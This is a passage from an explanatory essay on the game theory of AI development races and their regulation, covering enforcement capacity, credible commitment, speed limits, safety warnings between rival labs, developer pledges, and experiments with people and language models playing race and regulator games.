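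This may not apply well to the largest AI developers, because the model assumes many small players, none of which can bring down the policy alone. Angeletos and colleagues show that with one large player and very accurate information, only one outcome remains. A market with two or three leading developers falls between these two cases, and each developer might be important enough to defeat a rule by itself. The theory is probably a better fit for the thousands of businesses that build products on AI models.

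### Warnings that rivals discount

Developers can also issue warnings, and a government may have to rely on these warnings when it can't test the most advanced systems itself. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company gave access only to selected users who could help fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

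The 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines this kind of suspicion. In its model, two competing labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. One result is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they could lose their position in the race, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The other result is that a lab that selectively discloses evidence to make a danger look worse undermines trust in what it shares.

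Suppose a danger is real 20 per cent of the time. A lab always warns when the danger is real, and also warns 30 per cent of the time when it isn't, hoping to slow its rival. A rival that hears the warning should discount it and put the chance of real danger at only about 45 per cent. If the rival would start a safety project only when that chance is at least 60 per cent, the warning won't lead it to start one.

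Suppose the rival also has its own test, which gives an alarm in 80 per cent of real cases and 20 per cent of others. An alarm alone would raise the chance to 50 per cent, but an alarm combined with the warning raises it to 77 per cent, and the rival acts. This fits the paper's conclusion that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. A government laboratory that could repeat the test might therefore do more good than one that only passed warnings on.

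Proof that the danger is real can also make a rival speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes that everyone believes the warning and that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. A rival that sees a warning therefore suspects that it is falling behind, and may try to catch up. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they report less often than others with the same evidence. If labs gain little from reporting, there can also be an equilibrium in which no lab reports, because any lab that did would look advanced and provoke its rival.

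A government that rewards labs for public warnings can make this worse. In Ding's main example, a rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings when reporting is worth 4 to a lab before its costs. If a larger reward raises that value to 7, the lab warns more often, but the rival speeds up after every warning. Overall, the warnings then raise the chance of an accident by 0.077 percentage points, whereas with the smaller reward they lowered it by 0.024.

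Confidential reporting works much better. When labs in the first case can also report privately to those who can fix the problem, the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows to 0.159 percentage points. This works only if rivals don't learn of the private reports. A government that received one and promptly restricted the lab's model would reveal much of what the lab had tried to keep private.

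## Whether promises about future action can be believed

Better inspections cannot remove the fast equilibrium as long as the government acts on only one in six of the cases where it detects two fast developers. Suppose a new law requires the government to fine every fast developer it detects. The chance of a fine is then the detection rate *d*, whether one developer is fast or both are, so p1 = p2 = *d*. Going fast then gains a developer 3 − 10*d*, whatever its rival does.

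When *d* is above 0.3, each developer does better by going slow whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to go slow, and the government never collects a fine. At a detection rate of 0.6, both equilibria are possible under discretion, but only the slow one is possible under the rule.

When *d* is below 0.3, the government sees too little of what developers are doing for a binding rule to help. At 0.2, both developers go fast, each pays a fine one time in five, and the government has to carry out punishments it would rather avoid. Each developer earns 6 on average, compared with about 7.7 under discretion.

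Developers may also doubt that the government will obey its own law. Let *b* be the probability they assign to it obeying, and suppose that if it doesn't, it goes back to acting one time in six. Then p2 is *d* × (*b* + (1 − *b*)/6), and the fast equilibrium disappears once p2 exceeds 0.3.

| Detection rate | Belief in the rule needed to remove the fast equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 70% |
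| 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 1 | 16% |

Good detection can therefore make up for a good deal of doubt, but below 0.3 no amount of trust is enough.

### Why a government would go back on its word

In the earlier example, two widely used systems provide services worth 6 to the public and do harm worth 12 one time in six. A government that can measure the harm stops them only when it occurs, and the public gains 1 on average. If the government stopped them every time, the public would lose 4 on average. Before developers choose their speed, the government wants them to believe it will stop the systems every time. Once both developers are fast, it would rather leave the systems running in the five cases out of six where they do no harm. The promise is believable only if the government would lose more than 6 by breaking it.

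Economists know this problem best from central banking. Kydland and Prescott argued in 1977 that a policymaker with discretion can end up with a worse result than one that can commit. In the theory of monetary policy that followed, discretion leads to a single bad outcome, in which the central bank produces inflation even though zero inflation would be best. King and Wolman (2004) found in *Monetary Discretion, Pricing Complementarity, and Dynamic Multiple Equilibria* that discretion can produce two outcomes where commitment would produce one.

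In one model of monetary policy, each firm sets a price and keeps it for two periods, and half the firms set new prices in any period. The central bank then chooses the money supply, taking the older prices as given. If firms have raised their prices a lot, it supplies more money, because not doing so would distort the prices of some goods relative to others. The extra money raises costs, so each firm wants to set a high price if it expects other firms to do the same. The model has two equilibria, one with modest inflation and one with extreme inflation, and countries with similar economies could end up in either.

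If the central bank instead kept the money supply constant, a firm's best price would not depend on other firms' prices. The running example has the same structure, since a rival's speed matters only because the government reacts. King and Wolman expect multiple equilibria in other settings where a policymaker can't commit and people make choices based on expected future policy, which then responds to the conditions those choices create.

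A government can also commit to the wrong thing. In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) study enforcement whose resources are fixed in advance, whatever the amount of crime, and find that multiple equilibria arise naturally. A legislature makes this kind of commitment when it guarantees an AI agency a fixed budget. The budget fixes the number of investigators, so each developer's chance of a fine falls as more developers go fast.

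### Order in place of capacity

An agency that can pursue only one case at a time and wins half its cases can remove the fast equilibrium between two developers by announcing which one it would pursue first. The same method works in principle for ten. If the agency picks its target at random and all ten go fast, each has a 5 per cent chance of a fine and gains 2.5 by going fast. If the agency publishes an order, the first developer has a 50 per cent chance of a fine if it goes fast, whatever the others do, so it goes slow. The second can predict this and goes slow too, and so on down the list.

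*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) proves this for taxpayers who owe money to a government that can collect by force from only a few of them. Random enforcement has one equilibrium in which everyone pays and another in which nobody does. Enforcing in a known order leaves only the equilibrium in which everyone pays. However, a developer near the bottom of such a list, say the tenth, has to trust that the nine above it have all worked through the same reasoning, and people in laboratory experiments rarely reason beyond two or three steps.

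The agency can avoid this difficulty by threatening a few offenders at a time. Once they comply, it uses the same capacity to threaten the next few. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a summary of Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer's work on deterrence, calls this "dynamic concentration". No one has to predict what anyone else will do, because the agency can carry out every threat it has made. Kleiman and Kilmer also show that a larger agency can punish less, because fewer people break the rules.

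Kapon and colleagues tested the idea on 13,432 people in a district of Lima who had missed a tax payment. The district could seize money from about 400 bank accounts a month. With half of the taxpayers, it followed its usual practice of warning everyone at once and acting months later. With the other half, it made a list and gave the 400 people at the top a deadline, on average six weeks away. As people paid, others moved up to take their places. The district seized money from almost the same number of accounts in each half, 531 and 533. Over five months, the list brought in 9.2 per cent more tax than the usual practice, or 7.5 per cent more after a correction for a few large payments, and the district sent about a third as many notices and legal letters.

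The next 400 people on the list, whose deadline was 12 weeks away, became only slightly more likely to pay. Those lower down, who had no deadline, became slightly less likely to pay. An AI agency that worked through ten developers at six weeks each would take more than a year, and the last developers might well use that time to go faster. The Lima district had also refused to grant tax amnesties for two years, so people had some reason to take its threats seriously. An order of priority makes up for a shortage of investigators, but the agency must still be willing to act against whoever comes first.

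### How developers can tell that the government is bound

Bagwell argues that small errors in observing the first move can destroy the advantage of moving first. The argument applies to governments as well as developers. The text of a law is public, but developers may have only rumours about whether the government has paid for inspectors to enforce it.

Suppose funding an enforcement unit costs the government 1, and the government gains 2 for each developer that goes slow. A funded unit detects 60 per cent of fast deployment and fines every case it detects, so a developer that goes fast loses 3. Without funding there are no fines, and a developer that goes fast gains 3. Both developers receive reports on whether the unit is funded, and these are right 95 per cent of the time.

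If the developers were certain that the government had funded the enforcement unit, they would dismiss any report that it hadn't as a mistake and go slow. The government could then save the money and they would still go slow, so the developers have no good reason to be certain. If nobody chooses at random, the only equilibrium is the one Bagwell would predict, in which the government doesn't fund the unit and both developers go fast.

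Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that another equilibrium appears once players can randomise. In this example, the government then funds the unit 95 per cent of the time, and a developer that hears a bad report goes fast 28 per cent of the time. The occasional fast response gives the government just enough reason to keep funding the unit. The government's average payoff is 2.94, compared with 3 if developers could see the funding perfectly, so small errors in what they see reduce its payoff very little.

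It is less clear that people would reach this equilibrium. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, applied many different learning processes to Bagwell's example. Most of these processes allow the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage, and they often select it. The experienced players tested in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* did better than these processes. A government can also publish the unit's budget, staff and completed audits so that others quickly notice a cut.

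### Four ways to tie the government's hands

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order. President Biden's successor revoked his order on AI safety after about fifteen months, and the federal safety institute became a centre with a different remit. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) uses these reversals to argue that nobody can assume a government will keep sharing the goals of a safety policy.

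Even under a statute, officials often decide which cases to bring. A legislature could also let companies sue each other, but this would help least when both developers are fast, which is where the government is weakest. A slow developer that has lost 5 to a fast rival has a good reason to sue. If both are fast, neither wants a court to examine the practice, so private lawsuits would raise p1 more than p2.

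An *automatic trigger* takes the decision away from officials. For example, a permit could lapse as soon as the developer failed an audit, and anyone who wanted to keep the permit in force would have to intervene openly. However, the trigger would shut down harmless systems as well as harmful ones. This does no harm while the threat keeps both developers slow, but it could do considerable harm if they went fast by mistake.

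A legislature can also give enforcement to an *independent agency* that cares less about interrupted services. If the agency can't measure harm, it compares the average harm of 2 with services worth 6, so it will act if it gives those services less than a third of their value. If it can measure harm, delegation no longer works, because in five cases out of six the agency finds no harm, and even a very strict agency then gains nothing by stopping the systems. The legislature would have to give it a mandate to punish any breach of the rule, whether or not harm followed. The industry may also win the agency over in time by lobbying it and hiring its former staff.

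*Approval before release* keeps a system off the market if the government does nothing, whereas inaction after a release leaves the system in use. Suppose the public loses 6 from a shutdown, and 5 of that comes from disrupting users who rely on the systems. A system has no such users before release, so the public loses only 1 if the government refuses approval. That is less than the average harm of 2, so a government that can't measure the harm will refuse willingly. One that can measure it will approve harmless systems, but only after testing them, which is much of what it wanted from a slower pace.

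When a regulator has only one team, a second developer has to wait for approval, whereas a second offender would go unpunished if the regulator only investigated violations afterward. The wait gives developers and their customers a strong reason to press for quick approvals, and it may delay useful products for the public. Requiring approval before release also does nothing about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

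### A limit the regulator has no reason to change

A promise is easier to believe if the person who made it would still choose to keep it when the time came. Economists call a policy with this property *time-consistent*. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a time-consistent policy for a technology whose dangers nobody fully understands.

In the model, one firm decides each period how far to expand a technology, and it can't reverse an expansion. Both the firm and the regulator may learn about the dangers from the expansion itself or as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society does if the technology turns out well or suffers less if it turns out badly. The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what the firm wants.

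As in Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier model, the rule that does best in the worst case is a firm limit with no tax below it. They call this one an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information.

If the firm knew no more than the regulator, the best the regulator could do would be to control the technology itself, which the limit already does. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the limit. When a firm has more to gain or less to lose than society, any reason it has to hold back should also make the regulator want to go more slowly, so the firm's caution can only help.

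An example shows why the limit has to adapt. Suppose full release would either benefit society by 4 or harm it by 12, so it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. A regulator promises to allow only a small release for two years, whatever happens. After one year, new evidence lowers the chance of harm to 10 per cent. The expected value of full release is now 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 12 = 2.4, so the regulator wants to break its promise. It would have had no reason to do so if it had promised to lift the limit once the chance of harm fell below 25 per cent.

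Koh and Sanguanmoo identify three ways in which a regulator can come to regret a policy:

- The firm may speed up or stop in order to influence the next version of the rules.
- The regulator may learn enough to rule out the situations that justified the policy.
- Once the technology has grown, the regulator may lose its reason to follow through.

They prove that when there are finitely many possible technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that avoids all three and still gives the best guarantee against uncertainty about both the firm's knowledge and its aims. Some other policies match that guarantee by combining the same limit with payments below it, but the regulator would at some point want to rewrite those payments.

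The result does not show whether a government would punish a developer that broke the limit. The model assumes that the firm can't exceed the limit, and it includes no rival whose speed could weaken enforcement. In the running example, a limit would help for the same reason that limited testing does. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave monitoring and enforcement as open questions, and they think it may be too early for any policy action.

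### Promising both safety and speed

Some promises are hard to believe because the government may be unable to keep them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines two that appear together in proposals for slowing AI. The first is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month. The second is a deadline that limits how many months late any stage of development may arrive, so that a foreign rival doesn't overtake. Whether a government can keep both depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

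Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's scenario, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and sets a deadline that allows 12 months of delay. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a lab put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. All of them would take about 17 months, and the lab has at most 30. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can satisfy both promises.

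This calculation is generous, because a lab that puts everything into safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore also describes a plan that would work:

1. For 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research.
2. Its computing power meanwhile quadruples. It can then repeat the original 18-month programme with 12.5 per cent of its computing power, instead of the 50 per cent it would have needed at first.
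3. It spends the rest on safety until the programme ends.

The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. A regulator that could rule out any productivity below the assumed level could choose a plan under which customers lose 4.1 per cent. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, Gan's results don't show whether both promises can be kept.

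If safety research were half as productive as assumed, enforcing the ceiling would delay development by 25 months, and if it were a quarter as productive, by 52 months. A government that feared a rival 12 months behind would probably abandon the ceiling long before then, and developers could foresee this. Rules that fix how a lab divides its computing power would not change the development schedule, but the level of danger would vary. If safety research produced nothing, one such rule, which cuts capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer operating dangerous models.

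Each rule also requires the regulator to observe something different:

| Rule | What the regulator has to observe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | How the lab classifies its computing power, and the safety research it publishes |
| Minimum share for safety research, taken from customers | The same |
| Pause in which all computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
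| Pause in which research capacity moves to safety | That capability research stops and safety research is what it claims to be |
| Delay before a lab may use its newest models for research | Which model its researchers use |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The ceiling is the most direct promise of what the public wants, but it depends on a quantity that assessors can only estimate. It also allows more risk than it seems to, since a lab that stayed exactly at the scenario's ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance under the plan is much lower because its risk is well below the ceiling most of the time. Gan assumes that labs obey the rules and treats the rival as a fixed deadline, so we can't tell from the model whether either promise would be kept in a race.

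### The rush before a rule begins

If everyone believes an announced rule, it can do harm before it takes effect. Suppose both developers are slow, with p1 at 0.6 and p2 at 0.1. The government announces that in a year it will start fining every fast developer it detects, but will exempt any system already on the market by then. The announcement makes an early release worth more, because a rival that misses the date can't catch up later.

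Suppose this raises the market gain for going fast from 3 to 7. A developer now gains 7 − 6 = 1 by going fast alone and 7 − 1 = 6 by going fast alongside a fast rival. The slow equilibrium therefore disappears a year before the rule meant to protect it takes effect. By the time the rule begins, hospitals and banks may depend on both systems, which would give the government a reason to postpone the rule.

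The government could avoid this by applying the rule to everything released after the announcement. An early release would then bring no lasting advantage, the market gain would return to 3, and a developer that went fast alone would again lose 3. Enforcing the rule soon after announcing it would also help, though developers need some time to learn what it requires.

A rule that begins at a capability level instead of on a date can have the same effect. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that if stricter requirements apply only after certain capability milestones, labs may race to cross them sooner or conceal their progress, though it gives no example of either. Concealment would be the worse problem for a government that relies on detection, because the rule would lower *d* just when the government needed it to be high.

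### When a weak standard lowers safety

A rule that companies believe will be enforced can also lead one company to leave safety to another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A general developer builds a model to some level of safety, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

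Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally, and revenue equals the level of safety. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its existing level. The general developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. The general developer then earns 0.245, and the specialist earns only 0.005. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way, and a standard just above 0.375 would lower it by almost a quarter.

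The standard does harm only because the general developer expects the specialist to obey it. If the developer thought the specialist might ignore the law, it would have more reason to keep investing. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the specialist backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof covers a model in which safety is the only quality that matters and costs rise with its square, but they also find the effect in simulations that include performance.

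A stronger rule that covers both companies can leave both better off. If the general developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. A private agreement couldn't achieve this, because once the general developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75, and the general developer would earn only 0.125. The rule makes the specialist's promise believable, so the companies would be willing to pay up to 0.125 between them for it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could be one reason why AI companies call for regulation.

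### Developers' own pledges

Developers can also make promises without government involvement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance systems, describes how the leading labs write their own safety commitments, decide which risks these cover and judge whether they have met them. Labs have sometimes delayed or restricted a release because of their own tests. But rivals can undercut a lab that spends money on safety, which pressures it to weaken its commitments. A lab can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026.

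A pledge to stay slow is binding if the developer would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. In the market alone, a developer gains 3 by going fast, so it could bind itself by depositing slightly more than 3 with an outside body that can reliably detect a breach and would keep the money if one occurred. With p1 at 0.6 and p2 at 0.1, the developer could gain at most 2 by going fast, so a deposit of slightly more than 2 is enough.

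Whether a binding pledge is wise depends on how the rival responds. The table shows what happens if A binds itself to stay slow and B knows it.

| Government response | B's gain from going fast | B's choice | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Fast | 5 | 13 |
| Systems too widely used to stop (p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.1) | −3 | Slow | 10 | 10 |
| Law on everyone, which one fast developer triggers | −2 | Slow | 10 | 10 |
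| Tougher response to two fast developers (p1 = 0.1, p2 = 0.5) | 2 | Fast | 5 | 12 |

When the government would punish a lone fast developer, A's pledge removes the fast equilibrium and A never loses its deposit. Without a government, the pledge only causes A to lose customers to B. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's commitment to safety slows its rivals even without a government, but in that model the rivals' speeds are already strategic complements. In the last row of the table, A would do better to commit to going fast, because B would then hold back.

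Developer A can reduce its risk by pledging to slow down only if its rivals do, the condition Hassabis attached to a pause. Its rival B then has to slow down first and trust A to notice and follow. An unconditional pledge doesn't require A to observe anything, but B has to be able to check it. B can see at once whether A has released a new system, but may not learn for months whether A has kept a promise not to develop one, a lag that Fudenberg and Koh include in their model.

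## Testing the predictions against experiments and events

A fast industry could be the result of a prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, so its speed is not evidence that a slow industry was also possible. If the industry later slows down, that single equilibrium may have moved because the drawbacks of going fast grew. An analyst who thinks AI competition has two equilibria therefore needs evidence of something that would not happen if a single equilibrium had moved.

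### Signs of a second equilibrium

The most useful evidence is what developers do after a temporary change ends. Suppose two countries each have two developers, a fine of 10 and a slow industry. In the first country, the chance of a fine is 0.35 whatever the rival does, so there is only one equilibrium. In the second, p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.1. Each government cuts the fine to 4 for a year and then restores it.

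| Fine | First country (0.35 in both cases) | Second country (0.6 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Slow | Slow |
| 4 | Fast | Fast |
| 10 again | Slow | Fast |

In the first country, developers speed up when the fine is lifted and slow down when it returns. In the second, they stay fast after the fine returns because each now has a fast rival.

Persistence can have other causes. A developer that has signed long contracts for data centres may stay fast for years even in a market with one equilibrium. To distinguish this from persistence caused by multiple equilibria, researchers can ask whether the developer would slow down if it were certain that its rival would too. A developer in the second country would, because it earns 10 when both are slow and only 7 by going fast alone, while a developer bound by its contracts would stay fast.

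A sudden shift by the whole industry is weaker evidence of multiple equilibria, because it can happen when there is only one. In the first country, both developers switch at once when the fine falls below about 8.6, even though there is never more than one equilibrium. A single equilibrium can also move a long way when conditions change. In Gan's main scenario, the race takes 18 months. If a head start improves a lab's odds of winning only half as strongly, labs cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 8 per cent, and the race takes 29 months. Someone who saw only the change of pace might easily mistake it for a jump between equilibria.

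An industry that speeds up and slows down at different fines is stronger evidence of multiple equilibria. The first country's developers change speed at a fine of 8.6, whether the fine is rising or falling. In the second country, the two points are the fines of 5 and 30 calculated earlier.

Different outcomes under similar conditions would be the most direct sign of multiple equilibria, but there are too few cases to compare. The leading AI developers sell in many countries at once, so there is hardly more than one frontier industry to observe. Laboratory experiments can provide more cases by having hundreds of pairs of participants play the same game.

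If a public announcement changes the industry's pace without changing anyone's profits or fines, it probably does so by changing expectations. Most announcements also contain news about the market, so the ideal test would compare the response to a public announcement with the response to the same news sent privately to each developer. Even a much larger response to the public version would show only that developers care what the others expect, not that there are multiple equilibria, because Morris and Shin's publicity effect also appears in games with one equilibrium.

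### Why clustered releases prove little

AI companies often release models within weeks of each other. Each release may trigger the next, but the timing could also arise because the companies buy the same chips, read the same research and prepare for the same conferences.

Suppose two developers, A and B, both receive new chips in one month out of four. Each has an 80 per cent chance of releasing a model in those months and a 10 per cent chance in other months, and each ignores what the other does. Each developer then releases a model in 27.5 per cent of months, but B releases one in 61 per cent of the months when A does. The releases cluster only because both developers respond to the chips.

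An event that affects only one developer is more informative. A failed training run, a lawsuit or a fire in a data centre might delay A without affecting B's costs. The developers' speeds are probably complements if B then slows down, and substitutes if B speeds up.

Whether a market has more than one equilibrium depends on how developers react to large changes in a rival's speed, which are rare. Even accurate measurements of their reactions to small changes can mislead. In the steep case from earlier, which has a slow equilibrium and a fast one, a developer at full speed doesn't react when its rival slows from 1 to 0.8. It slows fully only when the rival falls to 0.6. In the gentle case, which has just one equilibrium, a developer responds to a small change in its rival's speed by changing its own speed half as much. An analyst who measured only small changes would therefore find the larger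 reaction in the market with one equilibrium.

### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closest to a laboratory test. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

Each participant raced an imaginary company against one other participant's. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice and position. As in Han and colleagues' race model, a safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5, and each company earned 1 point for the round if both were safe or 2 if both were unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe company earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending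 after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared them. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. In the 60 per cent treatment, for example, a winner that had been unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

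If players had to choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, there would be two equilibria at a maximum risk between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent. Below that range both players would be unsafe, and above it both would be safe. The table compares these predictions with the average share of unsafe choices from the second round onwards. The third column gives the result of the risk-dominance test.

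| Maximum risk | Equilibria with the two fixed strategies | Risk-dominant choice | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both unsafe | Unsafe | 64.0% |
| 60% | Both unsafe, or both safe | Unsafe | 55.8% |
| 90% | Both unsafe, or both safe | Safe | 56.4% |

Behaviour changed far less than the theory suggests. Against a rival that is equally likely to be always safe or always unsafe, a safe player can expect 32 points in any treatment. An unsafe player can expect 38 points when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but only 9 when it is 90 per cent. Risk dominance therefore predicts a large move towards safety between those two treatments, but the participants made no such move. No treatment had a risk above 92.1 per cent, so the experiment did not test the region where safety is the only equilibrium.

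The averages also can't show whether there were two equilibria. A rate of 56 per cent could mean that some pairs settled on safe play and others on unsafe play, or that nearly everyone switched back and forth. Pairs did differ, and the researchers estimated that a pair one standard deviation above the average had about 2.2 times the average pair's odds of an unsafe choice. Two equilibria would produce such differences, but so would chance pairings of two bold or two cautious people.

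Players could also react to each other, which changes the predictions. Always being safe is then not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments. A player whose rival is always safe can be unsafe once, gain a lead of half a step, and then copy the rival's safe choices. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this strategy wins the race with only about a 12 per cent chance of a setback. It earns about 97 points on average, compared with 59 for always being safe.

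When the researchers add two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting safe and the other unsafe, the equilibria at 10 and 60 per cent consist of unsafe play. At 90 per cent the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. A player who does this against an unsafe rival stays half a step behind and so never faces the setback. If both players do this, they always choose safe, whereas participants chose unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time.

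The researchers' imitation model, in which successful strategies spread, comes close to the data only if people barely respond to payoffs. In the best-fitting version, a player whose strategy earns 50 points less than another's switches to the better one 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

### What the participants responded to

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment afterwards, and its higher rate of unsafe play may be partly due to who took part. South Africans made up 69 per cent of its participants, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality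 and other characteristics, the differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant.

The findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the data are collected. The strongest is that participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one, as would be expected if unsafe choices were strategic complements. If a participant had just chosen safely and the race was about level, an unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds that the participant would choose unsafely in the next round by about 1.9.

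The evidence is weaker in the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout. In that analysis, the same effect multiplies the odds by only 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This test may be too strict, since one player's reactions to the other are part of what makes a pair unsafe.

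Winners and losers from the same pair also tended to have similar rates of unsafe play, but this does not support complements. Unsafe choices move a company faster, so the winner is always the one that made more of them. Sorting pairs this way creates a positive correlation even between people who ignore each other.

The effect in the paper's title is also less certain than the title suggests. After a round in which both participants had been safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to be unsafe in the next round, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappears or reverses.

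The game has no government, so it can't be used to test whether weak enforcement makes speed attractive. A fairly cheap extension could test this. In one group of pairs, players would face the same chance of a fine for being unsafe whatever their rival did. In another group, that chance would be lower when both players were unsafe. If the researchers then lowered the fine for a few rounds and restored it, the second group should stay unsafe more often than the first.

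### Language models as developers, regulators and users

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, added a regulator to the game and had copies of a language model play all three roles, using OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. The developer chooses whether to follow safety rules, the regulator whether to enforce them, and the user whether to trust the product. Following the rules lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5 and a fine lowers it by 1.5, so when users trust the product regardless, the developer does better by complying if the chance of enforcement is above one third.

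In one version of the game, the user trusts the product only if the regulator has a good reputation. When enforcement is cheap, there are two equilibria. Either everyone cooperates, or the user refuses the product, the developer ignores the rules and the regulator doesn't enforce them. In single-round games, GPT-4o tended towards the first outcome and Mistral Large towards the second, although the payoffs were the same for both models.

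The two language models' different training could also explain why they reached different outcomes under the same conditions, which would normally be the most direct sign of multiple equilibria. GPT-4o tended to cooperate even when enforcement cost the regulator 5 and brought in only 4, so that cooperation was not an equilibrium. Its choices therefore seem to reflect its training as well as the payoffs. Small changes in the instructions also affected the results. When Buscemi and colleagues told one player to be strict, aggressive or risk-averse, both models reached the uncooperative outcome in most cases.

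Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists, who can investigate either the developers or the regulators. Their mathematical analysis matters more here than the simulations. In the version where journalists investigate regulators, universal cooperation is stable under three conditions:

- Regulators gain more from people adopting AI than enforcement costs them.
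- The fine exceeds the cost of making AI safe.
- An investigation costs journalists less than they can expect to lose by guessing.

An outcome with no investigation, trust, safety or enforcement is also stable if unsafe AI harms its users. The conditions for both outcomes can hold at once, so this published model combines a regulator, several equilibria and imperfect observation. But the two outcomes come from trust between the groups, and each game has only one developer, with no rival whose pace could affect its own.

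Games like these can show whether a set of rules is clear enough for players to follow, and they can suggest hypotheses for experiments with people. They reveal little about how a real agency would behave, because a language model playing a regulator doesn't have to pay staff, face elections or deal with hospitals' complaints about a shutdown. These pressures make p2 lower than p1.

### Restraint that depends on a lead

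In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the revised policy promises to delay such a model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This fits the assumption that speeds are complements, because a company that holds back only while its rivals are behind will speed up as they catch up.

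A plain dilemma could explain the change just as well. Anthropic may have wanted to go fast whatever its rivals did, and the new condition allows it to. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, takes roughly this view. He told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". Evidence for complements would be a case in which Anthropic had a clear lead and delayed a model because of it. The condition also depends on what the company believes about its lead, which outsiders can't check.

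A dispute from the same period suggests that a government can punish a developer for restraint. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal with the department. The dispute was about how models are used rather than how fast they are developed, but the same treatment of a slow developer would matter in the running example.

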